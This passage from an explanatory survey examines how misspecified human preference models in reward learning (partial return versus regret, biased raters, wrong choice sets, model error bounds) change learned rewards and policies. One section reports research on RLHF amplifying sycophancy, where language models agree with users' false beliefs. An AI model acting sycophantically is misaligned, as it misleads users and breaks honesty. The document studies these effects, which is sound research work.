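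The table also leaves out two practical problems. The added constant does no harm in the tasks it covers, which never end, but it can do harm in tasks that end. The table also assumes unlimited data, so it doesn't show how much data is needed to estimate the extra state values that bootstrapped return requires.

Even people with correct beliefs can mislead a learner that assumes partial return if they judge by prospects. In Marklund and Van Roy's example, one action has a reward of 0 and another has a reward of 0.5, and either can lead to a state worth 1 or −1. Suppose the clips usually show the first action followed by the good state and the second followed by the bad state. The clips' bootstrapped returns are then 1 and −0.5, so the model predicts that 82% of viewers will prefer the first clip. The learner may wrongly conclude that the first action has the higher reward. If the clips mostly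 showed the opposite outcomes, the learner would conclude that the second action has the higher reward.

Confusing judgments of prospects with judgments of decisions is also risky when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 2 points and has a 10% chance of paying 100, so buying it gains 8 points on average. At temperature 1, viewers who judge by change in expected return will nearly always prefer a winning ticket to no ticket, but 88% will prefer no ticket to a losing one. If the clips show wins and losses as often as they occur, about 79% of all answers will favor not buying. A learner that assumes viewers judge by regret will infer that buying is a mistake, and its policy will forgo an average of 8 points each time it declines a ticket.

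### When the model of people's errors is slightly wrong

The choice rule can also be wrong. As mentioned in the first section, Hong and colleagues proved an alarming theorem and a reassuring one about inferring rewards from demonstrations. They measured the error in the model of the person by its *KL divergence*, which is zero if the model gives every action the right probability and grows as the model's probabilities get further from the right ones.

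The worst-case theorem applies when actions vary continuously, like pressure on a pedal. However small the permitted model error, there is some person whose behavior stays within it but whose reward the learner gets badly wrong, with a squared error more than half the largest possible between any two candidate rewards. This person departs from the model only at the exact actions in the dataset. An example is a driver who especially likes pressing the pedal 31.7% of the way down, but not 31.6%.

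This construction doesn't carry over directly to comparisons, because with only two possible answers, a model with a small KL divergence must give each answer nearly the right probability. But small errors can still matter when almost everyone agrees. Under the logistic rule, 99.9% agreement implies a score difference of 6.9, while 99.99% implies 9.2.

The reassuring theorem limits the average error:

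$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\text{person}\,\|\,\text{model})\big]$$

Here $\theta^*$ contains the reward parameters that a learner with the correct model would infer, and $\hat\theta$ contains those inferred with the wrong model. The constant $c$ is larger when changing the parameters has a clearer effect on the probability of the observed actions. The theorem requires these probabilities to vary smoothly, in a way that rules out the example of the driver who favors 31.7%. Hong and colleagues also found a simple navigation task that violates this requirement.

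The bound gives a reason to expect better models to help, but it can be too loose to guarantee much. For people who undervalue the future, Hong and colleagues bound the KL divergence with a formula that depends on the difference between the person's discount factor and the learner's. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 point, and discount factors of 0.95 and 0.99, the formula gives 640, which is far too high to be useful.

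Their experiments were more encouraging. On three grids, they simulated people who overestimated their control or undervalued the future. In a spacecraft-landing game, they simulated people who misjudged engine power or were still learning. They also collected landings from ten real people, who often crashed because they didn't allow properly for gravity. When the researchers gradually changed their model from a near-optimal pilot to an imitation of these people, the error in the inferred reward fell steadily, with no sign of a small model error causing a huge reward error.

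In these experiments, Hong and colleagues measured the accuracy of the reward, not the quality of the resulting policy, because a program may later work in a new environment where a small error in the reward can cause very bad behavior.

### When irrational people are easier to understand

A person who makes predictable mistakes can reveal more about their goals than a perfectly rational one. *Human irrationality* shows this with simulated drivers who want to merge into traffic and differ in how much they value speed. Drivers who plan seven steps ahead all merge in much the same way. Among drivers who plan three or five steps ahead, those who care enough about speed go off the road to overtake, so their driving reveals their goal. The table gives the results for a learner that knows how far ahead the driver plans.

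| Steps the driver plans ahead | Similarity of inferred and true reward (maximum 1) | Performance of a car that uses the inferred reward (normalized) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

The similarity of the rewards falls by almost two-thirds between the first row and the last, but the car's performance falls by only about 9%. The most accurate reward didn't produce the best driving either. Large errors in a reward may therefore have only a modest effect on a policy, at least when the car drives in the same environment.

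Irrationality helps only if the learner models it at least roughly correctly. A learner that treated predictable mistakes as random noise could reach less accurate conclusions than if it had ignored the behavior and kept its initial guess. In many cases, a learner that knew the type of mistake but not its strength did much better than one that assumed noise. Modeling shortsightedness with the wrong formula was also better than ignoring it.

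All these people were simulated, and they demonstrated behavior instead of comparing clips. Comparisons can work similarly. In the earlier gamble, the size of the prize could be learned only from noisy answers.

### The wrong set of options

A learner can also be wrong about what the person could have chosen. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper ones. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging and high prices.

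Freedman and colleagues simulated five types of this error on grids where a robot had to reach a goal and avoid lava. For each type, they measured how much return the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the person's real options. The median loss was zero for every type, since the error usually didn't change the policy. For four types, the average loss was also small, between −0.04 and 0.23 points. For the fifth, it was 2.06 points, and the worst single case lost 24.7.

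In that fifth type, the robot wrongly thinks the person could have taken the best route, and it doesn't know about some of the options the person did have. Suppose the person can choose only between two long routes through lava and takes the slightly better one. If the robot believes several shorter routes with less lava were available, it will infer that the person likes long routes and lava.

Freedman and colleagues also prove that the errors cancel on average if the person makes the same choice from either set of options and the robot is as likely to mistake the first set for the second as the second for the first. These conditions are unlikely to hold for a consistent human habit. In another simulation, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, and the robot lost 0.67 points because it didn't account for this.

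Comparisons have a practical advantage over demonstrations because they largely avoid the problem: the options are the two clips on the screen. However, a viewer who misses an important moment in one clip is in much the same position as the shopper.

### When raters share a bias

The policy can learn a bias that people share even if the choice rule fits their choices perfectly. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) study language models that agree with a user's false belief instead of correcting it. They measure raters' bias by averaging the log-odds that raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correction. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters exactly, these log-odds equal the differences in reward between the two answers. A positive bias then always gives agreeing answers a higher average reward, and weak optimization makes the language model agree more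 often.

If the Bradley–Terry model doesn't fit, this connection can break. Shapira and colleagues give a counterexample in which a positive bias doesn't lead to a higher average reward for agreement. The direction can also reverse. In a separate numerical example where it does, an agreeing answer beats a blunt correction 99% of the time but loses to each of two tactful corrections 80% of the time, and raters split evenly when they compare the corrections with each other.

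| Answer | Fitted reward |
|---|---|
| Agrees with the user | 0 |
| Blunt correction | −0.40 |
| Each tactful correction | 0.42 |

The average log-odds favor agreement by 0.61, but the fitted rewards favor correction by an average of 0.15. The model can't match all the percentages, because corrections that tie with each other would need the same reward, and the agreeing answer would have to beat each of them equally often. If every pair is equally common, the best fit matches how often each answer wins overall, and the agreeing answer wins only 46% of its comparisons.

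Shapira and colleagues also prove that a large enough bias will appear in the learned reward even when the model fits poorly. If all the relevant probabilities are between 10% and 90% and the model is wrong by an average of 5 percentage points, a bias above 0.56 in log-odds is certain to appear in the reward. A bias of 0.56 corresponds to raters choosing the agreeing answer 64% of the time in every such pair.

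Researchers tested for the effect in practice with many questions in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each question, they gave public reward models 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward for about 30% to 40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers then increased agreement on these questions and reduced it on the others. The experiment shows that this kind of error in the reward changes what a language model says, but not how much of the error came from raters' bias and how much from the way developers trained the reward models.

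### One response at a time

The choice between partial return and regret matters least when people compare single responses from a language model. Each clip then contains one action, and both clips start from the same prompt $x$. Subtracting the advantages of two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ removes the value of the prompt:

$$A^*(x,y_1)-A^*(x,y_2)=Q^*(x,y_1)-Q^*(x,y_2)$$

If nothing follows the response, each $Q^*$ is the reward for that response, so partial return, regret, change in expected return and bootstrapped return all predict the same answers.

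But most conversations continue. Suppose a user makes a vague request. One response guesses what the user wants, which is worth 2 points and ends the conversation. The other asks a clarifying question, which is worth nothing itself but leads to an answer worth 5 points. At temperature 1, raters who consider only the immediate reward prefer the guess 88% of the time, while raters who judge by regret prefer the question 95% of the time.

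Standard fine-tuning trains a language model to give the response with the highest learned reward, without considering later turns. Knox and colleagues point out that this is hard to justify if the learned number is a reward, because a program should also account for future rewards. If raters judge by regret, the learned number is an advantage, which already takes the future into account, so choosing the response with the highest advantage is correct for any discount factor. Knox and colleagues therefore argue that it makes more sense to interpret standard fine-tuning as learning advantages, although developers would run the same code under either interpretation.

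The argument makes the method coherent, but it isn't evidence that raters consider later turns. A rater who sees one response may judge only that response. The evidence that people judge by regret comes mainly from a driving game. The argument would also hold if raters judged by bootstrapped return with correct value estimates, since both responses start from the same prompt.

The difference between the models becomes important again when an agent works through many turns. Knox and colleagues identify two cases in which assuming regret leads to a different algorithm. One is when developers want a reward function that the program can add up over a whole conversation. The other is when people compare segments that contain several turns, which may begin from different situations or stop before the job is done. (Producing a response one word-piece at a time doesn't count as several turns, because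 the user doesn't reply in between.)

Adding up scores learned from single responses could also cause the van's problem with stopping. Depending on the undetermined constant, an agent may get a higher total score by prolonging a conversation or by ending it too soon.

### A recent project that used both models

Lin and Brown (2026) used both partial return and regret in learning safety rules from groups of people with different goals. They trained programs on six simulated control tasks, such as driving to a target without entering forbidden areas. In the table, a task score of 1 matches the score of a program given the true safety rules, and a safety cost of 1 matches the cost of a program that ignored safety.

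| Preference model | Average task score | Average safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Regret | 0.92 | 0.02 |

The averages are almost identical, but results on individual tasks differ more. A walking robot scored 0.90 with partial return and 0.76 with regret, while a swimming robot scored 0.88 with partial return and 0.99 with regret. With only three runs per method, some of this variation may be due to chance.

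These results show that either approach can work when its assumption is true. They don't show that the choice of model is unimportant, because each method received program-generated labels that followed its own preference model. The methods also trained their policies differently, since the regret version used contrastive preference learning. To find out whether the choice matters, Lin and Brown would also have had to give each method the other's labels.

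### Where a wrong assumption matters

| Distinction | When it changes the policy | Size of the effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| People judge by regret, learner assumes partial return | The program can affect when the task ends, or the map changes later | A difference in 75 of 1,080 runs on tiny grids; in the delivery game, little difference with 181 or more answers, once the data included early arrivals | Proof, simulation, people |
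| People add up rewards, learner assumes regret | An action with a better immediate reward leads to a worse state | A loss of 0.5 to 1 point per step instead of 0.1 in the two-state example | Worked example, simulation |
| People judge by prospects, learner assumes partial return | Clips end in states with different prospects | Can produce the worst possible policy | Proof |
| People judge by prospects, learner assumes regret | Outcomes depend on chance | A loss of 8 points per ticket in the lottery example | Worked example |
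| People judge decisions using a false map | The best route on the imagined map fails on the real one | Can prevent the program from ever reaching the goal | Proof |
| Model of people's errors is slightly wrong | Unknown, because the tests measured rewards | Average reward error at most proportional to model error, if behavior varies smoothly | Proof, simulation, landings by ten people |
| Learner treats predictable mistakes as noise | The mistakes favor a different goal | Inferred rewards can be less accurate than the initial guess; effect on policies less clear | Simulation |
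| Learner is wrong about the available options | The person couldn't choose what the learner thinks was best; rarely a problem with two visible clips | Median loss of zero, but an average of 2.06 points for the worst type | Simulation |
| Raters share a bias toward agreement | Even when the choice rule fits perfectly | Higher average reward for agreement on about 30% to 40% of test questions | Proof, tests of reward models |
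| Any of the four scores, for single responses | Only if the conversation continues | None if the response ends the task | Proof |
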